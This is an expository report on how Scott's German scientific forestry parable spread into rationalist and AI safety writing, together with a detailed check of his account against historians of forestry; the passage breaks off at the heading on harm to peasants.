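# How the Scientific Forestry Parable Entered Rationalist and AI Safety Writing

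## What is the forest story, and who has retold it?

The forest story is a short account of how German states remade their woodlands, told to make a point about something else. James C. Scott, a political scientist at Yale University, placed it near the start of *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book about why ambitious government schemes fail. It describes scientific forestry, the practice of measuring, planting and cutting forests by calculated plan, which German officials and foresters developed from the late eighteenth century. Two bloggers, Venkatesh Rao in 2010 and Scott Alexander in 2017, retold the story. Other writers have since used it in arguments about planning, measurement and artificial intelligence.

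In this report, "Scott" always means James C. Scott, "Alexander" means Scott Alexander, and "Garrabrant" means the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant.

### Scott's version

In Scott's telling, rulers in early modern Europe valued forests mainly for their annual timber revenue. Late in the eighteenth century, fiscal officials noticed a growing wood shortage, and foresters in Prussia and Saxony worked out how to estimate the amount of timber in a forest and its rate of growth. They then began to plant forests that would be easier to measure. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Many of these forests were monocultures, large areas planted with a single species, and Norway spruce became the standard choice because it was hardy and grew fast. The first rotation, the full cycle of planting, growing and felling a stand, takes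 about eighty years in Scott's example. It was so profitable that foresters made little effort to return to mixed woodland, although nearby peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines they had relied on. Trees grew less well in the second rotation. Scott quotes an estimate that two or three generations of pure spruce reduced production by 20 to 30 percent. He traces most of the damage to the simplicity of the new forest, which had poorer soil, attracted specialised pests and was more vulnerable to storms.

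Scott headed this part of the chapter "A Parable" and wrote that he was using the history of forestry "as a metaphor" for the way powerful institutions know and manipulate things, before going on to cities, villages and farms. He had therefore already made the story a parable before bloggers retold it. But a metaphor can illustrate a claim without supporting it, so even an accurate account of what happened in the German forests may not justify a conclusion about a city or a computer program.

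### The texts in order

- **1998:** Scott published *Seeing Like a State* with Yale University Press.
- **July 2010:** Rao introduced the book to his readers in Ribbonfarm's *A Big Little Idea Called Legibility* (2010), which gives forestry one paragraph.
- **June 2016:** David Manheim, a guest writer on Rao's blog, took up the misuse of measurements in Ribbonfarm's *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* (2016).
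- **March 2017:** Alexander reviewed Scott's book at length in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review: Seeing Like A State* (2017), and began with the forest.
- **March 2018:** Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished several ways in which pushing hard on a metric can go wrong.
- **2020:** A contributor to the online forum LessWrong posted *Legibility: Notes on "Man as a Rationalist Animal"*, an introduction to Scott's ideas that leans on both Rao and Alexander.
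- **2021 to 2026:** Alexander mentioned the book in seven posts on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, by the count of an online index to that blog, in its entry *Seeing Like A State*.
- **2026:** Sustrik (2026), in *James C. Scott: Seeing Like a State*, praised the book on LessWrong but complained that it has little to say about top-down science that worked, such as the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution.

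### The writers and their readers

Scott made his name by studying peasants. He directed Yale's Agrarian Studies Program and died in July 2024, aged 87. Political Science Now's *Renowned Sterling Professor Emeritus of Political Science James C. Scott Dies* singles out *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), his study of peasant resistance, for which he did fieldwork in a Malaysian village. The idea behind the later book came from his work on nomads and other mobile peoples. In a passage that Rao quotes, Scott recalls investigating why states try so hard to settle them, and coming to see these efforts as attempts to arrange a population for taxation, conscription and the prevention of rebellion. He chose forestry as his opening example after he had the idea.

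Rao's blog Ribbonfarm ran from 2007 to 2024, and its archive holds 1,133 posts by Rao and a changing group of guests. Rao counted Scott's book among the blog's "anchor texts" and recommended it to anyone who wanted to think in the blog's style. He was less interested in government than in companies and private life, where he thought people made the same mistakes on a smaller scale.

Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes under a pen name, contributed to LessWrong before starting his own blog. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a "community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality". According to a history on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Alexander joined soon afterwards as a regular contributor and started Slate Star Codex around 2013. Many LessWrong readers followed him there. The writers and readers around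 these blogs make up the rationalist community, and many of them worry about the dangers of advanced AI.

AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems, including systems that pursue the wrong objective. The field developed partly among the same people. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, traces modern work on alignment, the effort to make AI act in accordance with human values, back to Yudkowsky. He also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Garrabrant worked. Transformer calls LessWrong "a de facto gathering place for many alignment researchers". To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of the site, researchers must first win the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong.

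A story familiar to rationalists could therefore easily reach people working on AI. But the two groups are not the same. Much AI safety research now happens in companies and university departments, and what rationalist bloggers have read is a poor guide to what everyone in the field has read.

### Five terms

Five terms recur in these texts. Legibility, high modernism and metis come from Scott's book. Proxy and Goodhart's law come from the study of measurement, and Scott doesn't use either when he tells the forest story.

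Legibility, in Scott's sense, is how easily a distant authority can read, count and manage something. Alexander retells the book's example of surnames. In an old village, the same man might be called John Smith for his trade and John Underhill for where he lived. His neighbours could tell him from the other Johns, but a tax collector from the capital could not. Governments therefore insisted that each person keep one permanent surname, which made the village more legible to the collector but did little for the villagers. Commoners guessed what the lists were for and often resisted.

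Greater legibility can still be worth its drawbacks. Rao gives the example of clocks. Towns once kept their own time, which suited local life well, but modern railways and airlines could not have run without a common system of time zones.

High modernism is Scott's name for overconfidence in redesigning nature and society by scientific plan. In *Excerpt from Seeing Like a State*, he calls it a "muscle-bound" version of the faith in technical progress that came with industrialisation. An example would be a housing district of identical apartment blocks and wide boulevards, with homes and shops in separate zones, designed by planners who never asked how people had used the old streets. This attitude is separate from the wish for legibility, since a tax office may want a list of surnames without wanting to remake society. The term fits the German forest only loosely, because scientific forestry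 began around 1765 and Rao puts the heyday of high modernism in the first half of the twentieth century. Scott treats forestry as an earlier and narrower form of an ambition that later planners extended to whole populations.

Metis, a word Scott took from Greek, is practical, local knowledge that is hard to write down as rules. His example is riding a bicycle. A beginner can't learn to ride from written instructions alone, because staying upright depends on constant small corrections that only practice teaches. Another example, from Sustrik's review, is the harbour pilot, who takes over from a freighter's captain on the way into port because he knows the local sandbars, currents and traffic. Scott thought that planners who rely on general rules tend to overlook this knowledge, even though their plans depend on it.

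A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they want. Teachers and parents want children to learn, but nobody can observe learning directly, so they look at test scores. Manheim used this example in 2016 and warned that changing a score does not change the learning that produced it. If a student does badly in one statistics course, a more generous grade will not help them in the next one.

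Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people use it as a target. In the more technical wording that Manheim and Garrabrant quote, Goodhart expected statistical regularities to break down once someone put pressure on them "for control purposes". Most people know a later, shorter version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, that turning a measure into a target spoils it as a measure, which *Measure, manage, manipulate* quotes from a 1997 work. In the classroom example, once officials judge teachers by their pupils' scores, a teacher can raise the scores by drilling exam tricks, such as trying each multiple-choice answer in the equation until one works, even though the pupils still cannot solve the equation.

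Scott's book has a good example of Goodhart's law. In the eighteenth century, France taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, which an assessor could count without going inside and which gave a fair idea of a house's size. Peasants responded by building and altering their houses to have as few openings as possible. Scott says the harm to people's health lasted for more than a century, in a passage that Slate Star Codex reproduces. Unlike spruce trees, householders could see how the tax worked and act on it, so whether the forest story is also an example depends on how broadly one defines the law.

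### How to recognise influence

A link or a citation counts as evidence that one writer took something from another, but a resemblance does not, because the moral of the forest story is a common one. Farmers and ecologists have warned about monoculture independently of Scott, and anyone who has worked in a large organisation may have noticed that head office misunderstands the branches.

The LessWrong notes from 2020 pass the test easily. They copy out Rao's seven-step recipe for failure, quote Alexander on high modernism alongside Scott's own definition, and refer the reader to both blog posts. They started from another intermediary, a series of essays by Lou on the blog samzdat. A newcomer could get a fair grasp of Scott's ideas from that page without reading his book.

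The evidence for other connections is weaker. Alexander's review repeats the phrase "evenly-spaced rectangular grids" as a running joke about planners. Nine years later, Sustrik also writes of planting trees in rectangular grids. He may have picked up the phrase from Alexander, but it is also an obvious way to describe a plantation. Rao wrote almost seven years before Alexander, but Alexander was reviewing the book itself and quotes from it at length, so his version may owe nothing to Rao's.

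Manheim's 2016 post links to a piece on "imposed legibility" and mentions its "recipe for failure", a phrase from one of the headings in Rao's essay. This is good evidence that Manheim had Rao's account of legibility in mind, but no evidence that he was thinking about forests, which the post never mentions. His part in the 2018 paper is also not enough to trace that paper to the forest story. The paper itself would have to cite Scott, Rao or another version of the story.

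The test will miss some real influence, since people also pass stories on in conversation, which leaves no links. *The Aestheticising Vice by Paul Seabright*, a LessWrong post about a 1999 critical review of Scott's book, reports that people "often bring up" the book when they argue for metis over top-down design, and describes some of those conversations as shallow.

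## What did James C. Scott say about German forests?

Scott's account of scientific forestry runs to about eleven pages of *Seeing Like a State*. He was not a historian of forestry, and he describes his early education in the subject as limited. He took most of the early history from an essay by the historian Henry Lowood in *The Quantifying Spirit in the 18th Century* (1990), edited by Frängsmyr, Heilbron and Rider. Lowood wanted to explain how German officials came to manage forests by arithmetic, and he mentions the damage from monocultures in only one sentence, near the end. Scott relied mainly on *The Redesigned Forest* (1988) by Chris Maser, a critic of modern plantation forestry, for his account of that damage.

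### A forest reduced to one number

Scott begins by claiming that some kinds of knowledge and control require people to narrow their view. He says, admitting to slight exaggeration, that early modern rulers saw a forest as a single number, the revenue from the timber they could cut each year. He grants that they also cared about wood for ships and buildings and fuel for their subjects, and he adds in a note that they cared about deer and boar for the royal hunt.

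He quotes a seventeenth-century entry on the elm to show how much the figure left out. People made pumps, mill wheels, chopping blocks and coffins from its wood, fed its leaves to cattle when hay was expensive, and used them to heal cuts. Only the timber could bring in revenue, so the accounts omitted the leaves. They also omitted most wild plants and animals, and most of what people did in the woods, such as grazing animals, making charcoal, worshipping and hiding. Rulers did notice poaching, because it deprived them of wood or game. In *Seeing Like a State* Scott says that the state "typically ignored" the other uses. He adds in a note that the historian Ramachandra Guha thought this too weak, since states often tried to control or stamp out any use that interfered with their plans.

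Scott does not blame officials for simplifying, since he writes that nearly all analysis requires some abstraction. Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, he notes, treated forests in much the same way, as a source of products, taxes and profits. Later in the book he compares such simplifications to maps. A city map showing every pothole and bush would be almost as big as the city, and nobody could use it. He finds the state distinctive for how narrow its view of the forest was, how elaborately officials worked that view out, and how much power they had to remake the forest to match it.

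### From counting trees to calculating them

Foresters used to divide a royal forest into equal plots, one for each year of the growing cycle. If trees took eighty years to mature, they marked out eighty plots and felled one a year, assuming that equal areas would give equal amounts of wood. But their maps were poor, the valuable large trees were unevenly spread, and they measured cut wood only roughly, so officials could not rely on the results to plan budgets.

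By the late eighteenth century there was also less wood to count. Felling, some of it planned, had badly degraded many of the old forests of oak, beech, hornbeam and linden, and the regrowth was disappointing. Lowood adds that the Seven Years' War of 1756 to 1763 had left widespread devastation. A survey of the Palatinate, in south-western Germany, described some woods as so ruined that a bird could hardly fly from tree to tree. Officials feared that they would lose revenue and that peasants short of firewood would start poaching on a large scale. Several states held competitions to design a more efficient stove. Scott later contrasts the new plantations with "diverse old-growth forests", but by his own account many of those forests were in poor condition before the planting began.

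Around 1760, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, a forest inspector in Saxony, began to promote a better way of measuring wood. His assistants walked side by side through the forest, carrying nails in several colours, one for each size of tree. Scott says there were five sizes. Each assistant judged the size of every tree he passed and marked it with a nail of the matching colour. At the end, they counted the nails they had left. An assistant who started with 500 red nails and came back with 380 had marked 120 trees of the size assigned to red. Beckmann knew from experience roughly how much wood a tree of each size would give, so he could multiply that amount by the number of trees of each size and add the results to estimate the total.

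Scott says Beckmann did this on a carefully chosen sample plot, which foresters could use to estimate the whole forest. Lowood describes the nails without mentioning a sample plot, and associates sampling with later, more mathematical foresters. The difference is small, but it makes Beckmann look closer to the later science than he does in Scott's source.

Those later foresters replaced much of the counting with geometry. Carl Christoph Oettelt, a surveyor, proposed treating a tree as a cone, with a volume of one third of its base area times its height. Until then foresters had commonly valued a tree in proportion to its diameter. This was a serious error, because a cone twice as wide as another of the same height has four times the volume. To learn how much of a stack of firewood was air, Oettelt also had the wood chopped into small pieces and measured each piece. He found that a stack of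 about 110 cubic feet contained 14 to 18 cubic feet of air.

This work produced tables for a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*. A forester could look up, for example, how much wood a typical sixty-year-old pine of a given height and girth would contain on good soil. Instead of measuring every tree, he could sort the trees on a sample plot into classes, take their volumes from the table, multiply up to the whole forest and apply a price. Heinrich Cotta, who ran a forestry school and wrote a widely read manual, expected foresters to learn to match a tree to its entry in the table by eye. Scott finds it paradoxical that ignoring everything except saleable wood allowed an official, for the first time, to take in an entire forest from his desk.

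Scott borrows three "watchwords" of scientific forestry from Lowood: minimum diversity, the balance sheet and sustained yield. Minimum diversity was at first mainly a rule of calculation. Foresters treated the trees in a class as identical and trusted that individual differences would cancel out. The balance sheet compared the wood people took from a forest with what the forest could bear. Sustained yield meant cutting no more each year than the forest could keep supplying. To ensure this, Georg Hartig, one of the founders of the science, drew up a plan that extended into the twenty-first century. Scott later blames scientific forestry for, among other things, its "relatively short time horizon". That is hard to reconcile with Hartig's plan, although even a plan that long could be wrong about the soil.

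### Replanting the forest to fit the tables

Scott thought the decisive step came when the foresters went from simplifying their description of the forest to simplifying the forest itself. They cleared the ground and planted straight rows, often of a single species. Lowood places this change in the nineteenth century, after the main textbooks had appeared. Scott quotes Lowood's statement that the new forests turned the *Normalbaum* "from abstraction to reality".

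Scott describes several practical advantages of the new forest. Crews with little experience could work in it by following written rules. Foresters could predict the harvest more accurately and sell merchants logs of a uniform size. Experiments, such as trying a fertiliser, were easier to interpret because the trees in a stand no longer differed in species and age. Foresters also learned to calculate the best year to fell a stand, when one more year of growth in the old trees was worth less than a year of growth in their replacements, after allowing for the cost of felling and replanting.

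Neatness then became a goal in itself. Inspectors looked over a forest much as an officer reviews troops, and a guard whose section was untidy could expect trouble. Workers hauled away fallen trees and branches partly to make the forest look neat. Scott returns to this habit when he writes about cities and farms, where he thinks planners often assumed that something worked well because it looked orderly.

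The plan never fully succeeded. Fires, storms, insects, disease and uneven ground disrupted it. So did the people who lived nearby, who kept grazing animals, making charcoal and taking firewood because no forest service could police such large areas. Scott says foresters applied the principles "as rigorously as was practicable" to most large German forests during much of the nineteenth century. He claims the foresters left a lasting mark on the forests, but he doesn't claim that all of Germany became a perfect grid of spruce.

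Foresters also had a better reason than tidiness for choosing spruce, which they first planted to restore mixed woods that people had overused. The first rotation was so profitable that they had little reason to return to mixed woods. Woods in which about three quarters of the species had been broadleaf became forests of mainly Norway spruce or Scots pine.

### Success and its costs

Scott calls the short-run result a "resounding success". The new forests reversed the decline in the wood supply, gave more usable timber, brought in more money from the same land and could be harvested sooner. This short run lasted a full rotation, a long time in human terms. Scott does not quantify these gains. The only percentage he gives for timber production is the later loss, so readers cannot compare the two.

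Other countries copied the German methods. Gifford Pinchot, an early head of the United States forest service, trained at a French school with a German-style curriculum, and the British hired a German, Dietrich Brandis, to assess and manage the forests of India and Burma. German forestry was more varied than what other countries copied. In a note, Scott mentions the forester Karl Gayer (he spells it "Geyer"), who argued for mixed woods and natural regrowth. Lowood also describes Gayer's call for a return "back to nature". Brandis proposed community forests in India alongside state-run timber forests, but British administrators vetoed the community forests. Scott suspects that officials chose the parts of German forestry that best suited management and revenue. Some of the sharpest early critics were foresters, so the note weakens any simple contrast between foolish foresters and wise outsiders.

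Scientific forestry harmed peasants living near the forests from the start, and Scott calls the change a disaster for them. Even if the spruce had kept growing equally well for ever, families would still have had nowhere to graze their animals. The foresters left this loss out of their accounts, along with damage to soil, water and wildlife. Scott's two complaints are that scientific forestry neglected things other people valued, and that it eventually did badly at producing wood, the one thing it was designed to produce.

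### What went wrong with the spruce

For the second complaint, Scott relies on Richard Plochmann, a German forester who wrote about his country's forestry for an American university in 1968. Plochmann was criticizing his own profession, and he recalled in a 1969 interview that he had foresters on both sides of his family (Forest History Society, 2022). Scott took the key passage from Maser's book, which quotes it at length. In it, Plochmann says that the damage took about a century to show clearly, and that many pure stands grew excellently in the first generation but declined in the second. The 20 to 30 percent loss is his conversion of a drop of one or two site classes, the grades foresters use to rate a stand. He calls the drop "a well known and frequently observed fact".

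The figure applies to pure spruce, and Plochmann compares later crops with earlier ones, not with the old mixed woods. Suppose the first spruce crop gave 100 units of timber and a later one gave 75. The later crop would still be an improvement if the worn-out wood that the spruce replaced had been giving 50 units, but not if it had been giving 90. Scott does not say whether later spruce crops yielded more or less than the wood they replaced. The passage he quotes also does not include the measurements behind the estimate, although he reports that David Smith, a forestry professor at Yale, confirmed the general pattern.

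Plochmann also explained why the trees did worse, and Scott puts most of the explanation in a note. Spruce has shallow roots, but when foresters first planted it where broadleaf trees had stood, its roots could follow the deep channels left by the old roots. By the second generation the soil was more compact, the roots stayed near the surface, and the trees could reach fewer nutrients. The first crop had also benefited from the rich humus that broadleaf leaves form as they rot. Spruce needles rot much more slowly and leave an acidic layer. This layer washed nutrients out of the soil and harmed the small creatures and plants that break down litter, which slowed the rotting further.

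In the main text, Scott writes that the first rotation was living off the "soil capital" of the forest it replaced. Part of the harvest came from fertility that the spruce could not replace, so foresters who judged spruce by its first crop made a mistake similar to treating an inheritance as income.

Foresters made things worse by clearing away dead trees and fallen branches to keep the forest orderly and easy to access. Dead wood shelters insects, birds and mammals that help build soil, and it returns nutrients to the soil as it rots, so removing it left the soil thinner and poorer. Scott adds that the word *Waldsterben*, "forest death", entered the German language to describe the worst cases, but he cites no source for this.

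His other explanation is risk. A storm that flattens tall old trees of one species will usually spare smaller trees and other species, and a disease that kills oaks may leave lindens unharmed. In a stand of identical spruce, the same storm or insect can destroy nearly everything. Pests that specialised in spruce had plenty of food, and their numbers grew to epidemic levels. Scott compares a mixed forest to a merchant who sends out many ships of different designs, and so is unlikely to lose the whole fleet. The comparison supports only the argument about risk, not the one about exhausted soil, which could make a plantation decline even without a storm.

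German foresters were also among the first to notice the damage and try to repair it, using methods they called "forest hygiene". To replace the hollow trees they had removed, they put up nest boxes for woodpeckers and owls. They raised ant colonies and placed them in the forest, where local schoolchildren looked after them, and they brought back several species of spider. Scott found these examples in *Silent Spring* (1962), Rachel Carson's book about the dangers of pesticides. Carson admired them as a way to control insects without poison. Scott is less impressed, saying that the results were mixed and that the foresters were trying to imitate a living forest while still planting a single species of conifer.

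Foresters also learned slowly. Scott points out that three rotations of trees might take two hundred years, or the working lives of about six foresters, whereas a farmer can see three crops of maize in three years. A forester who planted spruce would probably die before anyone knew how the second crop had done. Scott wrote in 1998 that the results of the third rotation were not yet known for most modern forests.

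### What the story does in the book

Scott uses the forest as a metaphor for powerful institutions, including large companies as well as governments. He says that in the forest, commercial and bureaucratic thinking were the same. He warns that it is dangerous to take apart a complex and poorly understood system to get more of one valuable thing out of it.

Scott then compares forestry with taxation, but notes that trees, unlike taxpayers, "were not political actors". People who disliked a tax could move away, hide what they owned or rebel, so an official had to estimate how much they would put up with as well as how much they had. Later in the book, Scott gives the example of French householders who did without windows to reduce their tax.

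Scott returns to the forest in the third chapter, where he describes how governments became interested in redesigning whole societies. If officials could create a more suitable forest, he asks, why not a more suitable population? But he does not argue that forestry caused the later schemes.

In his introduction, Scott says that a full-scale disaster requires four conditions together. The first is the administrative ordering of nature and society through maps, registers, standard measures and similar simplifications. He calls these ordinary tools of government, as necessary for welfare programmes as for tyranny. The second is high modernism, which supplies the wish to remake society. The third is an authoritarian state willing to use force to carry out the plan. The fourth is a society too weak to resist, perhaps because of war, revolution or economic collapse. In the third chapter he reduces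 the list to three by treating high modernism as a more ambitious form of administrative ordering.

Scott does not check the German forests against these conditions, and they fit only in part. The first is clearly present. The foresters had some of the confidence of later high modernists, but much narrower aims. They had state power behind them, although Scott says that eighteenth-century governments lacked the force and detailed knowledge to carry out more intrusive schemes. The villagers who kept taking firewood were evidently able to resist. By Scott's definition, then, the forest was not one of his full-scale disasters, which include the Great Leap Forward in China, collectivisation in the Soviet Union and forced resettlement in Tanzania. A reader who knows only the forest story could easily miss that Scott's most serious charge is against unchecked power, and that he thought high-modernist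 plans could encourage useful reform where planners had to negotiate with citizens.

The four conditions explain how a government comes to impose a bad plan on people who do not want it. Scott acknowledges that they do not explain why the plan fails, and the forest example is most useful to him in explaining that. He thinks every formal scheme depends on informal work that the scheme leaves out. Workers can bring a factory to a halt without going on strike, for example, by following every rule to the letter. In his last chapter he describes two East German factories that survived thanks to two kinds of employee. One improvised repairs to old machines, and the other drove around the country with soap, wine and other goods to barter for spare parts. Neither job appeared on the official chart. The first spruce crop similarly depended on soil that broadleaf trees had built up over a long time,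 which the yield tables did not account for.

Scott says he is not arguing against the state as such, or for leaving everything to the market. He says companies also standardise and simplify, but for them it must be profitable. He accepts that high-modernist schemes have benefited people in countless ways, and that the societies planners wanted to replace were often cruel and unjust. His final position on monocultures is also milder than the parable suggests. He writes that an old-growth forest may produce less than a plantation in the short run, and that a simplified forest might be relatively stable if the stresses on it are modest and predictable.

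## How well does Scott's account match the history of German forestry?

Scott took the beginning of his story from Henry Lowood and the end from Richard Plochmann, two authors who were explaining different things. Lowood, in the volume edited by Frängsmyr and colleagues, argued that historians of forestry had neglected the surveyors and mathematicians of the late eighteenth century, who made forest management a matter of calculation. His evidence is largely manuals, school curricula and book reviews. Plochmann argued that a tree grown in a pure stand outside its natural habitat becomes weaker and less able to resist its enemies. In the passages Scott uses, neither author follows a particular forest from its first survey to a disappointing second crop.

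Manuals may not show what foresters did. In *Wood and Forestry in German History* (1996), published two years before Scott's book, the environmental historian Joachim Radkau counted the "complicated relations between forestry ideas and practice" among the field's open questions. The manuals also conflicted. Hartig told foresters to follow a few general rules and ignore "arbitrary" details of nature, but Cotta and his colleague Johann Hossfeld designed plans that foresters could adjust to local conditions.

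### Dates and places

Scott says scientific forestry developed between about 1765 and 1800, largely in Prussia and Saxony. Lowood supports the dates, at least for forestry as a subject with its own schools and literature. Germany's first forestry school, first forestry journal and first book with "forestry science" in the title all date from 1763.

The main ideas were older. In 1713 Hans Carl von Carlowitz, a Saxon mining official who feared that the smelters would run out of fuel, argued that people should not take more wood from a forest than it grows. Historians usually credit him with the German term for sustainability, but *The invention of sustainability* (Warde, 2011) reports that it was already in use in the 1650s. According to *Contemporary research in forest history in Germany* (Küster, 2013), landowners were planting new woods, mainly of conifers, from the beginning of the eighteenth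 century. That was decades before Beckmann's assistants used nails to count trees. In Scott's account, foresters first simplify the forest on paper and then replant it to match. This may describe the large, regular plantations of the nineteenth century, but some people were planting conifers before yield tables existed.

Scott simplifies the geography of early scientific forestry. Prussia became a centre of the new science, but Lowood says that even under Frederick the Great its forest posts were comfortable jobs for retired soldiers. Much of the early work took place elsewhere. The first forestry school was in the Harz, Oettelt worked in Saxony-Gotha, and Johann Peter Kling drew up instructions for unusually detailed forest maps in the Palatinate and Bavaria.

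The historian Richard Hölzl questions whether the science was purely German. In *Der "deutsche Wald" als Produkt eines transnationalen Wissenstransfers*, an article on how knowledge of forestry crossed borders, he cites the French writer Duhamel du Monceau, whose works on forestry appeared in German between 1762 and 1766. This corrects the usual account, in which Germans invented the science and other countries copied it. It barely affects Scott's argument, which would work equally well if the foresters had been French.

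### The wood shortage

Scott writes that officials "became aware of a growing shortage of wood", which implies that the shortage was real. Historians dispute this. According to Szabó's *A New Woodland History for Europe*, writers on the subject assumed for most of two centuries that uncontrolled use had led to a "timber famine" and that scientific forestry was the answer. Forestry academies produced much of this history, and it justified their profession. Historians began to question it in the 1970s, and in 1986 Radkau published an article on what he called the "alleged" energy crisis of the eighteenth century.

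Küster compares the old alarm about wood to modern fears about oil, which people keep expecting to run out. In *The fear of wood shortage and the reality of woodland in Europe*, which covers roughly 1450 to 1850, Warde finds people at all levels of society predicting disaster. If people gave the same warning for centuries, a warning from 1770 is not strong evidence that wood was running out then.

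High prices are not reliable evidence that trees were scarce either. In *Woodlands*, a survey of European forest history, Grewe (2011) points out that one seller or a few often controlled a local market, so wood could become more expensive while there were still plenty of trees. Transport was also costly, so wood from remote forests was often worth selling only to trades that could use it as charcoal or potash. A town might therefore be short of firewood while trees stood unsold in the hills. Rulers often regulated the market to keep ironworks, saltworks and glassworks supplied, and a shortage for those trades was not necessarily a shortage for everyone.

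Radkau thinks the main problem was institutional. Jared Farmer's review of Radkau's later book on wood, quoted in *Farmer reviews Radkau, "Wood"* (2013), explains Radkau's argument that villages had long regulated their woods through customary rights and wood courts, and that the "forest famine" was a crisis of moving from this system to central control, not an ecological collapse. Grewe takes a middle position. He thinks rulers used the alarm to gain control of a valuable resource, but also that it is "indisputable" that people were gradually overusing the woods. In most places both were true, and only local evidence can show which mattered more.

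Scott presents the officials as responding to a real problem, so he is kinder to them than some later historians. He also generously credits the new forests with reversing the decline in the wood supply. Grewe reports that by the 1860s Germany could no longer meet its own demand and was importing wood, mainly from the Baltic. Meanwhile, coal was replacing firewood. If Germans worried less about wood in 1880 than in 1780, imports and coal deserve some of the credit along with the foresters.

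### From mixed woods to conifers

Later historians agree with Scott that the forests became more uniform. Grewe writes that between about 1750 and 1850, forests of one or two species, with trees all the same age and height, replaced varied woods in many parts of central Europe. He gives no figure to compare with Scott's estimate that about three quarters of the old woods were broadleaf.

Scott's description of the starting point is less accurate. Pollen evidence shows that people had already changed the woods he calls "old-growth forests," a term that suggests something close to nature. Pollen can survive for thousands of years in layers of peat, so researchers can count the grains in each layer to work out which trees grew nearby at the time. Küster describes how beech became rarer once people settled permanently and began to use the woods intensively. Oak and hornbeam, which tolerate repeated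 cutting, became more common. Grazing also helped oak by opening up the woods, because young oaks need light. By the eighteenth century, Grewe says, surveyors sometimes could not tell whether they were looking at a thin forest or a pasture with trees.

The foresters were thus replacing one landscape shaped by people with another. Scott is still right that the older one was more varied. Grewe says the edges of its clearings had far more kinds of tree than the later conifer forests. But the older woods were diverse partly because villagers had been cutting and grazing them for centuries, so the history does not support the contrast between wild nature and human planning that readers can easily take from the story.

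Scott also compresses a change that took more than two hundred years and had several causes. Early planters chose conifers because they grow quickly even on poor, overused soil. Some conifer plantations did not replace woodland. Küster includes a photograph of an old spruce plantation on former medieval ploughland. Nationalism encouraged planting in the nineteenth century, when many Germans came to see woodland as their country's natural landscape. Another wave followed the Second World War, when the Allies demanded timber as reparations. Gabriel Popkin describes this wave in a *Science* article excerpted in Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany*. Foresters planted spruce and pine where beech and oak would have grown naturally. These post-war stands were well short of eighty years old when Scott published his book in 1998, so they could not yet show how a second crop would do.

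### The decline in the second generation

The moral of the story depends most on this claim, which has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. Plochmann, the source of Scott's figure of 20 to 30 percent, was too young to have seen the early crops himself. He told the Forest History Society that he was sent to officer training in 1944. He was therefore reporting what his profession believed. He may have been right, but Scott does not supply the measurements that would settle the question.

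Lowood partly supports Scott's account. He says that German resistance to mathematical forestry grew after "natural devastations" caused largely by monocultures, and he dates Gayer's protest to the end of the nineteenth century. But the timing is awkward for Scott. If a rotation takes eighty years, as Scott says, a stand planted in 1820 would have been felled in about 1900, and foresters could not have judged its successor until well into the twentieth century. Much of the damage that worried Gayer's generation must therefore have occurred in first crops. Storms and insects can destroy a first crop, but the slow soil exhaustion that Plochmann describes would show mainly in the second.

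Scott writes that the harm became "painfully obvious only after the second rotation of conifers had been planted". This fairly summarises Plochmann's point about growth, but it treats two problems as one. Many foresters saw the danger from storms and pests much sooner, and some had tried to plan for it. Lowood explains that the chessboard layout Cotta favoured could be arranged so that older stands sheltered younger ones from the prevailing wind.

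Lowood also quotes a much more favourable verdict, about a page after the *Normalbaum* sentence that Scott borrowed. In 1938 Franz Heske, writing for American foresters, praised a century in which Germany had turned "depleted, abused woods" into "well-managed forests with steadily increasing yields". Heske wanted other countries to adopt the German system, so he was not a neutral judge. Still, he and Plochmann could both be right. A country's total output can rise as foresters restock bare and damaged land, even if the second spruce crop on a given plot grows more slowly than the first. Plochmann's figure is for individual plots, so it doesn't show whether Germany had more wood in 1938 than in 1780.

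Scott says the first spruce crop lived off the "soil capital" of old-growth forest. But planters often chose conifers because the soil was already poor, and villagers had long been carrying away fallen leaves to fertilise their fields. Such land had less capital to use up. Spruce on former ploughland also wouldn't have found the deep root channels that Plochmann thought had helped the first crop. The soil-capital explanation makes good sense where spruce directly followed healthy broadleaf woodland, but it is less convincing for Germany as a whole.

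The evidence for the other half of Scott's case, that uniform stands are fragile, has become stronger since he wrote. Popkin describes a couple in eastern Germany who owned nearly 500 hectares of forest, much of it neatly arranged spruce. A storm felled many of the trees in January 2018, drought weakened the rest, and bark beetles spread from the dead trees to the living ones. Spruces that had looked healthy died within three weeks. By the time Popkin wrote, drought and beetles had killed more than 300,000 hectares of trees in Germany since 2018, over 2.5 percent of its forest. This fits Scott's warning about pests and storms well, but Popkin puts much of the blame on a warming climate, and the deaths do not show that second crops grow more slowly than first ones.

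### *Waldsterben*

Scott made one plain mistake in *Seeing Like a State* when he applied the term *Waldsterben* (forest death) to the worst of the failing spruce stands. The term became common in the 1980s for a different problem, widespread tree damage that many people blamed on air pollution.

According to an account published by the FAO, the United Nations agency for food and agriculture, the suspected causes at the time included acid rain, sulphur dioxide and ozone. People expected the damage to spread so quickly that spruces and pines with symptoms would need felling within three years, and the spruce and silver fir of the Black Forest would die off within ten. Many experienced foresters were sceptical. Plochmann had described a much slower decline in 1968, before the alarm began.

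Public feeling was intense. *Forestopia* (Imort 2000), a thesis on the political uses of the German forest, quotes a forestry professor who warned in 1984 that there would be a revolution if politicians did not save the forest. It also cites a journalist who later called the episode a "mass psychosis". Historians have since studied the episode as a case of environmental alarm, and *Deutsche Umweltgeschichte*, a survey of German environmental history, lists several of their works.

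Removing the term "forest death" would not weaken Scott's argument, because his evidence for the decline comes from Plochmann. But the term suggests hillsides of dead trees, while a loss of 20 to 30 percent means that living trees produce less wood.

### The harm to peasants

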